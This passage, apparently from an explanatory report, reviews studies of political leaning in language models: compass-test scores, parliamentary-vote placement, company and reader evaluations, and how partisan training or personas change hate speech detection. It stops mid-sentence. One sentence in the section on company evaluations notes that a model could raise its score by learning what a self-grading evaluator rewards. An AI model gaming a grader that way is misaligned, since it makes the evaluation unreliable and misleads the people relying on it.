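Qwen 3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Debevc and colleagues compared the two modes in English, using matched prompts with and without an assigned political role. Reasoning moved the economic score by -0.33 points on average, with a 95% interval from -0.56 to -0.18. It moved the social score by -0.20, but this shift differed between models and its interval included zero.

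The two modes also used different sampling settings and length limits, so reasoning may not have caused the whole shift. Scores varied less from prompt to prompt in reasoning mode, particularly on the social axis, where the typical spread fell by almost half. But the average also moved, so the narrower spread does not mean that reasoning estimates the same position more accurately.

The models scored 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian when they wrote a reply with reasoning than when they chose an answer immediately. These figures are rough because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly. Still, the economic shift is in the opposite direction from the one Röttger and colleagues reported for free text. No general rule converts a multiple-choice score into the position a model would take in its own writing.

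### Artefact or average tendency?

The evidence largely supports the view that the exact coordinates are artefacts of the test. A difference of two points between two models, or between one model before and after training, can come from a change of wording or language. Scores from very small models may contain no political information, and forcing a model to answer can hide its usual reluctance to take sides.

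But artefacts of format do not explain why the larger models consistently lean the same way. Debevc and colleagues' reordering rules out a preference for one position or label. A tendency to agree cannot explain the economic result either, because agreeing is left-wing on exactly half the statements. For the social statements, the researchers calculated directional agreement separately for those where agreeing is libertarian and those where it is authoritarian, then averaged the two. A model that always agrees would score 50% on this measure, not 70%.

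Newer models also seem less sensitive to wording than the two that Röttger and colleagues tested. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models with ten wordings based on Röttger and colleagues' own. Differences between models accounted for 97% of the variance in economic PCT scores and 95% in social scores, while wording accounted for less than 1% of either.

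These percentages depend on how far apart the models are. If the models' average economic scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the shared effect of the wordings would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. That figure excludes cases where a wording moves one model left and another right, but all the remaining variation, including those cases, would come to only about 0.3 points, so changing the wording would rarely move a model to the other side of the map.

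The economic leaning is also stable across questionnaires. Across Sakhawat and colleagues' models, economic scores on the PCT correlated strongly with those on 8Values (0.92) and SapplyValues (0.91). The social axis is harder to interpret. PCT social scores had almost no correlation with SapplyValues' measure of authority (0.03) but a strong one with its measure of cultural progressivism (0.72). "Libertarian" may therefore be a misleading name for the social leaning the models share.

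The data thus indicate that larger models lean left on average under the conditions researchers have sampled. A different mix of languages or instructions would give a somewhat different average. The models also may not lean left on every subject. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) distinguish between how reliable a leaning is under different prompts and how consistent it is across policies. An average over 62 statements can be reliable even if a model leans left on some policies and right on others.

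A repeatable score may also be a poor predictor of what a model does in other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models classify the political bias of 1,063 news articles and found that questionnaire scores did not significantly predict the models' errors. This is only weak evidence against a connection, because 26 models is a small sample and nearly all of them had similar politics on the questionnaires.

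## Measuring leaning from survey items, votes, free text and readers' judgements

PCT scores depend heavily on the prompt, and few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. Researchers, journalists and AI companies have therefore tried other ways to measure a model's leaning. Some use better-documented surveys or the voting records of parliaments. Others have human readers or another model judge chatbots' answers to political questions.

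### Statements from an academic survey

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that there is little documentation of how the PCT's makers developed and tested its statements. Some statements, such as one about astrology, also have little to do with politics. The researchers therefore added political statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades to measure people's attitudes. This gave them 89 statements in total.

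The researchers had GPT-4 write two more versions of each statement, a paraphrase and one with the opposite political meaning. They combined the three versions with ten ways of asking for a response and ran every prompt three times on 11 models, which produced 88,110 answers. Nine of the ten ways let the model reply in its own words. They then trained a classifier on 1,320 hand-labelled replies and used it to sort the answers into "agree", "disagree", "neutral" and "unrelated".

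To score a model, they first calculate its net agreement with the statements of each political side, leaving out unrelated answers:

net agreement = (agree - disagree) / (agree + disagree + neutral)

They then compare the two sides:

bias score = (net agreement with right-wing statements - net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of the left-wing statements, disagrees with 20% and is neutral on the rest, so its net agreement with the left is 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its net agreement with the right is -0.2. Its bias score is then (-0.2 - 0.4) / 2 = -0.3.

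A model that agrees with everything has a net agreement of 1 with both sides, so it scores zero. The formula cancels out a model's tendency to agree, which on the PCT can move it along the social axis. But a score of zero is as ambiguous here as on the PCT.

None of the 11 models was clearly on the right. GPT-3.5 leaned well to the left, while GPT-4 was close to zero, which fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 rarely took a side even under pressure. In all three families of open models, the versions trained to follow instructions were further left than their base models, which scored around zero. Rozado's study left the source of the lean open, and these results suggest that it comes from the later training. However, many of the base models' replies were unrelated or too unclear to classify, so their scores are uncertain.

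The choice of questionnaire also mattered. Faulborn and colleagues report rank correlations between the PCT and the World Values Survey of 0.60 for cultural issues and 0.71 for economic ones. Of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 models, the two questionnaires therefore put 44 in the same order on cultural issues and 47 on economic ones. The PCT made GPT-3.5 look more left-wing overall than the World Values Survey did, but on welfare its PCT answer was the more right-wing of the two. It agreed with a PCT statement that people who refuse work should not expect support, and also with a World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone.

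The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide which answers are left-wing. Two of the researchers made these judgements and agreed often but not always. One of the original statements praises a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, and GPT-4's "political opposite" praises a democratic leader who works with parliament. If the first counts as right-wing, choosing parliamentary democracy is enough to shift a model's score to the left.

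### Votes in parliament

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) used motions on which real parties had voted instead of labelling statements by hand. They collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the introductions often contain persuasive language. They then told each model to vote for or against each motion, with abstention as a third option for the Spanish ones.

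The researchers placed the models on the same map as the parties using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10 on economic and social issues. They fitted a formula that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The formula explained more than 80% of the variation in the experts' ratings of parties that were not used to fit it.

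In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the far right, but their positions on the map were more moderate. On the Dutch motions, they scored roughly 4 to 6 on the economic axis, a range that includes centre-left parties and the midpoint of the scale. On the social axis they scored around 5 to 6, closer to parties such as the Christian democratic CDA than to the progressive Dutch parties, which scored 1 to 2. These Dutch scores don't fit the researchers' description of the models' social values as liberal-progressive.

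One possible reason for the moderate positions is that models vote less consistently than parties. Votes that follow no party line tend to put a model near the middle of the map, just as random answers do on the PCT. The smaller models sometimes changed their votes when the researchers reworded the prompt, although the overall pattern stayed the same.

Votes are also an imperfect guide to ideology. A governing party may reject an opposition motion that it agrees with, for example to protect its coalition. A model's tendency to say yes could matter here too. If left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing ones, a model that approves almost everything will agree more with the left, whatever its politics. The models tested were mostly small and are now old, the best known being GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B.

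Chen and colleagues also tested whether a party's name changes a model's vote. They kept each motion the same but attributed it to each party in that parliament in turn. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when the prompt names no party, and 550 when it attributes them to the Spanish far-right party VOX, the model's index for VOX is -5%.

Most models became less supportive when the prompt named a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. Naming a left-wing party sometimes increased support, but this effect was weaker and varied more between models. The experiment comes closer to measuring author-side bias than a questionnaire does, because the models judged identical text differently depending on its supposed author. Still, a hate speech detector usually receives only the text of a post and does not have to decide whether a policy is a good idea.

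### How AI companies grade their own chatbots

Users are more likely to ask a chatbot why politicians disagree about immigration than to ask it to vote on a motion, and its answer can be slanted even if it never states an opinion. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test built around such questions, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The company took the topics from US party platforms and cultural debates. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. On immigration, the neutral prompt asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

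A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, reads each answer and penalises five things:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint ("user invalidation")
- amplifying the political stance in the user's prompt ("user escalation")
- presenting political opinions as the model's own ("personal political expression")
- emphasising one side when the user has not asked for a one-sided answer ("asymmetric coverage")
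- declining a political question without a valid reason ("political refusals")

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst-case scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers that OpenAI created as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

Unlike a PCT coordinate, this score doesn't show whether a model leans left or right. A chatbot that flatters left-wing and right-wing users equally would score poorly without leaning either way. The best evidence of a leaning is that charged liberal prompts made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. The models rarely dismissed the user, so this difference probably means that they went along with charged liberal prompts more often, not that they rebuked the users more often.

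OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. The figure is so low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so it is a poor guide to how often a political question gets a biased answer. For example, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones if 1% of responses were political, but 10% if only 0.1% were.

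Anthropic published a test of even-handedness in November 2025. It uses pairs of prompts that make similar requests from opposing political perspectives, so that a grader can compare how the model treats the two sides. The comparison can expose differences, such as a full essay for one side and a hedged summary for the other, that are hard to see in a single answer. But a model could treat both requests equally and still favour one side when a user asks an open question.

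Both companies use their own models as graders. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, criticises this in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, arguing that a model may not detect a slant it shares and that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves. He adds that models' grades often differed from American readers' judgements in his own research. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models graded. OpenAI says it built the evaluation to train its models as well as test them. A future model could therefore improve its score by learning what this grader scores highly.

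The Free Systems article praises Anthropic for reporting Claude Opus 4.5's even-handedness, refusals and ability to offer opposing perspectives in the system card published with the model. Hall would like companies to add evaluations by users and independent organisations.

### What readers perceive

Hall's own approach, developed with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, was to let readers decide what is slanted. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them.

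*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of 30 questions, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a smaller left slant in the models of seven companies. Readers perceived a slant four times as large in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they saw as the least slanted.

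The agreement between the parties matters because partisans might be expected to see bias against their own side. A left slant seen only by Republicans could have reflected their own position, but Democrats had less reason to see one. In a later run with models released by late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left slant in only three of five models, so the parties agreed less broadly.

One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw its answer as left-leaning. They rated an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers less biased and said they trusted them more.

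Readers' judgements of slant do not measure accuracy. Harrison reports Hall's own warning that users may find a wrong answer neutral or a correct one slanted. The judgements also depend on who the readers are. An answer about health insurance that most Americans consider left-wing might seem ordinary in Denmark, so the results cannot be applied directly to a detector that a company uses worldwide.

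The Washington Post's 2026 test looked at the arguments in the answers instead. It put political questions to six chatbots and counted how often each gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
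| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The right-wing platform Gab advertises its model Arya as built on conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. OpenAI's penalties for personal opinions and asymmetric coverage seem to target this kind of one-sided answer, so a low average score on the company's test does not rule out a strong slant on particular questions.

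Counting arguments can also penalise a model for a reasonable answer. When models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which helped it count as balanced. The Decoder objects that on some of the topics, right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

Google's models were the least slanted in both the reader study and the Post's test, but results for xAI's Grok are less consistent. Readers rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning in the first run and Grok the most left-leaning in the second. In the Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. In May 2026, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle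 with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.

These results do not necessarily contradict each other. The tests used different questions and probably different versions of Grok, and a model can lean different ways on different issues. For example, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights in the Post's test. A model's average over 30 topics would be a poor guide to how it handles posts about transgender people.

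### From political answers to decisions about posts

All of these methods record what a model says about politics when it responds to a survey statement, votes on a motion or answers a user, but they do not measure how it classifies what other people write.

In the news test by Sakhawat and colleagues, questionnaire scores did not significantly predict errors, but the models were still not equally good at recognising extreme bias on the left and on the right. An instruction that makes a chatbot's answers sound neutral may likewise leave its decisions about other people's posts unchanged. Testing this requires giving the model posts to classify.

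## Experiments that change a model's training data

Researchers can test whether political leaning affects hate speech detection by changing a model's leaning and checking whether its errors change too. One way to change the leaning is to train the model on partisan text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. Their models were small and are now old, but the study traced both how training text changed the models' political leaning and how that leaning affected their errors on hate speech.

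### Left and right versions of one model

Feng and colleagues started with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to fill in missing words in text. They collected six text datasets of roughly equal size. Three contained news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and three contained posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political communities on the discussion site Reddit. They wanted to know whether ordinary partisan text can make a model biased, so they used a classifier to remove potentially hateful passages. They then continued RoBERTa's training on each dataset separately.

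The researchers measured each version's leaning with the political compass test (PCT). RoBERTa cannot write an answer, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose" filling the gap. Training generally moved the scores in the direction of the text's political leaning. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, the model's social score went from 2.97 (authoritarian) to -3.03 (libertarian). Most of the other shifts were relatively small, and training for longer on more text did not push the model to the extremes of the political compass.

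For the hate speech test, the researchers fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and the four partisan versions on the same labelled posts with the same settings. Biased labellers, or a shortage of examples for some group, would affect all five classifiers, so neither could by itself explain a difference between them. Differences between GPT-4 and Llama 3, for example, would be much harder to interpret, because those models differ in size, developer and nearly all of their training.

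The design isolates the effect of training on partisan text, which is not quite the same as the effect of a political leaning, because left-wing and right-wing Reddit communities also differ in their slang, favourite topics and the groups they talk about. A model trained on many arguments about race may become better at classifying posts about race, whatever its score on the PCT. The hate speech test also left out the versions trained on centrist and non-political text, which would have shown how much additional training of any kind changes the errors.

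### The Hate-Identity dataset

The labelled posts came from Hate-Identity, a dataset that Yoder, Ng and colleagues built for *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) to study whether a classifier trained on hate against one group can recognise hate against another. The dataset combines four English-language collections that record which group each hateful post attacks. The posts come from news comment sections, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

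The dataset has 159,872 posts, 30% of them hateful. It is divided into ten sets by target group: Black people, Muslims and Arabs, LGBTQ+ people, Jews, Asian people, Latinx people, women, Christians, men, and white people. The set for women has 27,960 training posts, while the sets for Christians and men have just over 1,800 each. The harmless posts in each set either concern the same group or have no recorded target.

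The ten target groups do not include political groups such as Republicans and liberals. Feng and colleagues sorted the posts only by target, not by author, so their results cannot show whether a left-leaning detector wrongly flags more posts by conservatives. In a parallel test on misinformation, they sorted statements by source and found that the left-leaning versions of the model were stricter with right-leaning outlets. That finding may not apply to hate speech, because deciding whether a news claim is false is a different task from deciding whether a post is hateful.

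### Small differences in accuracy

Partisan training barely changed overall performance. The original RoBERTa had a balanced accuracy, as the study calls it, of 88.74%. The partisan versions ranged from 88.34% for right-leaning Reddit to 88.78% for left-leaning Reddit. The differences were somewhat larger for individual target groups:

| Accuracy by target of the hate (%) | News, left | Reddit, left | News, right | Reddit, right |
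|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Asian people | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Latinx people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
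| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities, while right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. The results support the first half of this claim fairly well. For six groups, including Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, both left-leaning versions were more accurate than both right-leaning versions, usually by one or two points.

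The evidence for the second half of the claim is much weaker. White people are the only group for which both right-leaning versions did better than both left-leaning ones, and the two closest versions differed by 0.13 points, or about two of the 1,560 test posts. On hate against men, the right-leaning Reddit version was the worst of the four. On hate against Christians, only the right-leaning news version stood out.

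The results by group also have no error bars. With 1,560 posts, an accuracy of 86% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, although comparing classifiers on the same posts is somewhat more precise. The set for Black people has 11,776 test posts, so the choice of posts is unlikely to explain the gaps there. However, fine-tuning the same model twice gives slightly different classifiers. The published recall figures correspond to whole numbers of posts, such as 363 of the 478 hateful posts about white people, which suggests that each comes from a single run.

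### Missed hate and false alarms

Feng and colleagues also published precision and recall for each group in an appendix, and from these one can calculate the two error rates behind the accuracy figures:

| | Hate against Black people missed | Harmless posts in that set flagged | Hate against white people missed | Harmless posts in that set flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, left | 15% | 8% | 28% | 8% |
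| Reddit, left | 13% | 9% | 24% | 11% |
| News, right | 15% | 10% | 27% | 8% |
| Reddit, right | 13% | 12% | 27% | 7% |

The right-leaning versions were less accurate on hate against Black people because they flagged more harmless posts, not because they missed more hate. The left-leaning Reddit version caught the most hate against white people, but it also flagged the most harmless posts and had the lowest accuracy in that category.

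These figures do not support the natural reading of the headline, that a right-leaning detector would protect Black people less and a left-leaning one would ignore hate against white people. The study illustrates its claim with a racist post about Asian people that both right-leaning versions missed and both left-leaning versions caught. But across all the hateful posts about Asian people, the four versions had nearly the same recall, between 87% and 88%.

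The training text still had some effect. The two Reddit versions caught almost the same share of hate against Black people, but the right-leaning one flagged 12% of the harmless posts and the left-leaning one 9%. The right-leaning version was worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones in this set, not just stricter. The difference may come from its political leaning or from the way right-leaning Reddit communities write about race.

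A much larger gap appears in all four versions, which missed 24% to 28% of the hate against white people but only 13% to 15% of the hate against Black people. Since the left and right versions share this gap, its main cause is probably something else they have in common, such as the fine-tuning data. The training set for Black people has 17,664 posts, and the set for white people has 2,328. Yoder and colleagues found that classifiers trained on hate against one group often do badly on hate against another, so a shortage of examples could matter a great deal. It isn't the whole explanation, because all four versions also missed at least 20% of the hate against women, the group with the largest training set.

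*Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that fine-tuning data largely explains differences in how classifiers treat groups. A company that wants to reduce these differences may therefore gain more from improving the labelled examples used for fine-tuning than from changing the politics of the underlying model. In the paper's own experiments with BERT, a model closely related to RoBERTa, larger versions made fewer false positive errors for every group.

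### Combining partisan models

Feng and colleagues propose combining several models with different political leanings in an ensemble. Their ensemble scored 90.21% overall, compared with 88.78% for the best single model. An ensemble needs more computing, and people may have to settle cases in which the models disagree. Continuing RoBERTa's training on partisan text took about 48 hours on the researchers' computing cluster, and RoBERTa is very small by current standards.

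The improvement may have little to do with politics. Combining classifiers often raises accuracy because some of their random mistakes cancel out, and the researchers compared their ensemble only with single models. An ensemble of versions trained on the same kind of text would have been a better comparison. The published results also give only the ensemble's overall performance, so they do not show whether it performs more evenly across the ten groups.

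Their other proposal is to choose training text that suits the task. To detect hate from white supremacists, for instance, a developer could train a model on text from communities that criticise white supremacy. The error rates above suggest that left-leaning text might reduce false alarms in such a task, but they give little reason to expect the model to catch more hate. Training on new text is also expensive, and *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) describes prompting a model with a political persona as a more accessible alternative.

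### Where a leaning comes from

Feng and colleagues showed that training on partisan text can change a model's political leaning, but developers rarely set out to train on one side's writing. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

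Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio of left to right was between 1.7 and 2.6 in the general text from which the models first learned, and between 4.5 and 6.3 in the examples that developers later used to turn OLMo 3 into an assistant. Classifiers that lean left themselves could distort these counts, so the researchers also sorted news articles in the general text by the known leaning of their outlets. They found an imbalance in the same direction.

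They then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the positions the models took when answering questions. The correlations averaged 0.88, but each is based on only eight points, and the researchers stress that they do not establish a cause. The match was already strong in OLMo 3 before its assistant training, which suggests that the general training text sets the direction of a model's political leaning.

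*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. In tests of ten models on texts in 37 languages, texts from social democratic parties consistently had lower perplexity than texts from far-left, far-right and nationalist parties. Training the models to follow instructions hardly changed the pattern.

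This is compatible with Faulborn and colleagues' finding that instruction-trained models lean further left than their base models. Training on general text may set the direction of the lean, and later training may strengthen it or only make the model's answers more consistent.

### Reward models

Later training can also give a chatbot a political leaning through a reward model, a separate model that scores possible answers. Developers usually train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. If the reward model gives left-leaning statements higher scores, this process can unintentionally shift the chatbot to the left.

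In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

People's choices are subjective, so the researchers also trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of facts and three sizes of the Pythia model, and removed the little political content they found. Left-leaning statements still received higher scores in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the preference usually grew with model size. The models could have been reacting to style, for example if a word like "not" appeared more often in both false and right-leaning statements. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model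 that looked only at short sequences of words. Style could explain the result for one dataset but not for the other three.

The cause is therefore still unknown. *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions the possibility that the models already associate truth with certain political views and that training on facts strengthens the association. Another possible cause is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the paired statements, phrased the left-leaning ones more convincingly.

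The preference varied by topic. Both kinds of reward model favoured right-leaning statements on taxation, but left-leaning ones on climate change, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Immigration and LGBTQ+ rights are more relevant to hate speech than taxation is, but Fulay and colleagues did not test hate speech detection.

Reward models can also inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that Llama-based reward models favoured words about individual achievement, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. The difference appeared even when both were trained on identical human choices. It concerns psychological values rather than political leaning, but it shows that later training does not necessarily erase what a model learned earlier.

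*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual goals of alignment training, including harmlessness, already overlap with left-leaning principles. If so, some of a model's left-leaning bias would come from the rules developers choose to teach it, even if its training text were perfectly balanced.

### Fine-tuning newer models

Fine-tuning can shift a modern model's political leaning with much less text than Feng and colleagues used. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions. They trained one version on right-leaning answers and another on left-leaning ones, all written in dry academic prose that didn't mention parties or politicians.

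The models' answers also shifted on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.19 to the right for one version and 0.17 to the left for the other. The same training moved the smaller Gemma 3 12B by only 0.04 and 0.09. Fifty examples of workplace advice, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15. A company could therefore change a model's politics by accident while adapting it to another task.

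Some of the changes concerned groups that hate speech rules protect. When asked what it thought about Black people, the right-leaning economics model attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences, not discrimination. Training also made both the right-leaning and left-leaning models more extreme than the original in their answers to two sets of questions, one designed to draw out far-right views and the other far-left views. If such a model also made different errors on hate speech, the cause might not be its new leaning.

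Not every dataset shifts a model's political leaning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) tested the hypothesis that training on support for particular teams would make a model more liberal or conservative, but found no clear shift in either direction. Other studies train models on political content directly. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) trained identical models toward conservative or liberal answers and estimates that shifting a leaning takes two to three dozen examples. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned four models on six political topics to study how a stance on one spreads to others. These experiments measure the political views in a model's answers, not how it moderates posts.

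Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, studied a task closer to content moderation. They collected YouTube comments on US news videos about LGBTQ+ issues and had a Democrat, a Republican and an independent label each one as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant toward LGBTQ+ people. They then fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3 8B, each on the labels from one political group, and ran them on 50,000 new comments from each of three news channels.

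The copies trained on labels from Democrats and from independents agreed with each other more than either did with the copy trained on Republicans' labels. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67, compared with 0.57 for each pair that included the Republican copy. The Republican copy gave a positive label to one comment defending transphobia, while the other two gave it a negative label.

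Even two copies of the model trained on different Democrats' labels would disagree somewhat, and the study does not measure how much. "Negative" is also a broader category than hate speech. Still, the experiment complements Feng and colleagues' work, which gave every classifier the same labels but varied the text it was trained on beforehand. Pofcher and colleagues started from the same model and varied the labellers' politics. Their result suggests that a detector can acquire a political slant from its labellers.

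## Experiments that give the model a political persona

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a socialist advocate or a conservative politician. It can change the politics of a model's answers without further training. Researchers give the same model the same posts under different personas and compare its decisions.

Persona experiments, like Feng and colleagues' experiment, keep the posts and gold labels the same throughout. Feng and colleagues had only one model for each kind of partisan text, but researchers can repeat a persona test with hundreds of descriptions, so one odd description is unlikely to produce the result.

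The main weakness of persona experiments is that researchers ask the model how someone else would judge a post, so the answer depends on what the model has learned about such people, including stereotypes. A person can guess how a political opponent would react to a joke without sharing the opponent's politics, and a model may be doing something similar.

### Sixty personas judge memes

Stefano Civelli, Pietro Bernardelle and Gianluca Demartini ran an early test of this kind in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*. They used IDEFICS-3, a small model that reads images as well as text. They took 200,000 short descriptions of imaginary people from PersonaHub, a public collection, and had the model answer the PCT as each of them. They then chose 60 personas, 15 from the outer part of each quadrant. As each persona, the model classified 1,000 memes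 from each of two datasets as harmful or not.

If a persona's politics shaped these decisions, two personas from the same quadrant should agree more often than two from different quadrants. The researchers compared all 1,770 possible pairs using Cohen's kappa and found that sharing a quadrant made almost no difference. On Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, the average kappa was 0.863 within quadrants and 0.851 between them. On MMHS150K, a collection of Twitter posts, it was 0.817 within quadrants and 0.806 between them.

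One reason may be that many of the descriptions have little to do with politics. The libertarian-left examples include a sports fan "who doesn't follow college basketball", and one of the libertarian-right examples is a department head who doubts the value of e-learning. The labels reflect how the model answered the PCT in each role, but the roles give it little basis for judging whether a meme is hateful.

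The researchers therefore ran a second test with 40 personas from the two ends of the economic axis, this time labelling each one left-leaning or right-leaning in the prompt. Results on Hateful Memes hardly changed. On MMHS150K, personas now agreed more within each group (kappa of 0.859 for right-leaning and 0.849 for left-leaning personas) than between groups (0.807). The model matched only 59% of the gold labels on MMHS150K, compared with 91% on Hateful Memes. MMHS150K may therefore contain more borderline cases, where a persona could more easily change the model's decision.

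Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of disagreements. If two personas disagree on 5% of memes, the disagreements may be random, or one persona may be the stricter one every time. The second case would be a bias, and kappa could still be high. The published results do not include separate error rates for left and right personas.

### Choosing 400 extreme personas for each model

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to six models. Three process only text. These are the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The other three, including IDEFICS-3, also process images. According to the University of Queensland, the study has since appeared in *Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology*.

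Each model answered the 62 PCT statements as each of the 200,000 personas, or 12.4 million answers per model. The researchers then scored the personas within each quadrant:

score = 0.6 × (distance from the centre / largest such distance) + 0.4 × (1 - distance from the diagonal / largest such distance)

The diagonal is the line on which the economic and social scores are equally strong. A persona at (-6, -6) lies on it and is about 8.5 points from the centre. A persona at (-8, -2) is about 8.2 points from the centre but 4.2 points off the diagonal. The first gets the higher score because it is clearly both left-wing and libertarian.

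The researchers used 400 personas to judge general hate speech, taking the 100 highest-scoring from each quadrant. For a separate test on political posts, they chose the 200 personas furthest left on the economic axis and the 200 furthest right.

They made this selection separately for each model, so a persona counts as left-wing only if that model gave left-wing answers in the role. This is safer than relying on the persona's label, because a model may not give answers that match it. When Debevc and colleagues told their models to answer as an authoritarian leftist, the seven models above 1 billion parameters gave economic answers that leaned left 74% of the time, but their social answers leaned authoritarian only 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In one case, Gemma 3 27B rejected the PCT's statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality.

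### Similar accuracy, different strictness

Each text model classified 10,000 posts from Hate-Identity, the dataset that Feng and colleagues had used. Adding personas barely changed average accuracy, which rose from 77.4% to 78.7% for Llama 8B, from 78.0% to 78.3% for Llama 70B and from 80.8% to 81.3% for Qwen. The image models classified 458 memes, and accuracy was also stable for two of them. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3%. With a persona, it flagged only 3% to 6% of the memes.

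The share of posts or memes that each model flagged did depend on the persona's politics:

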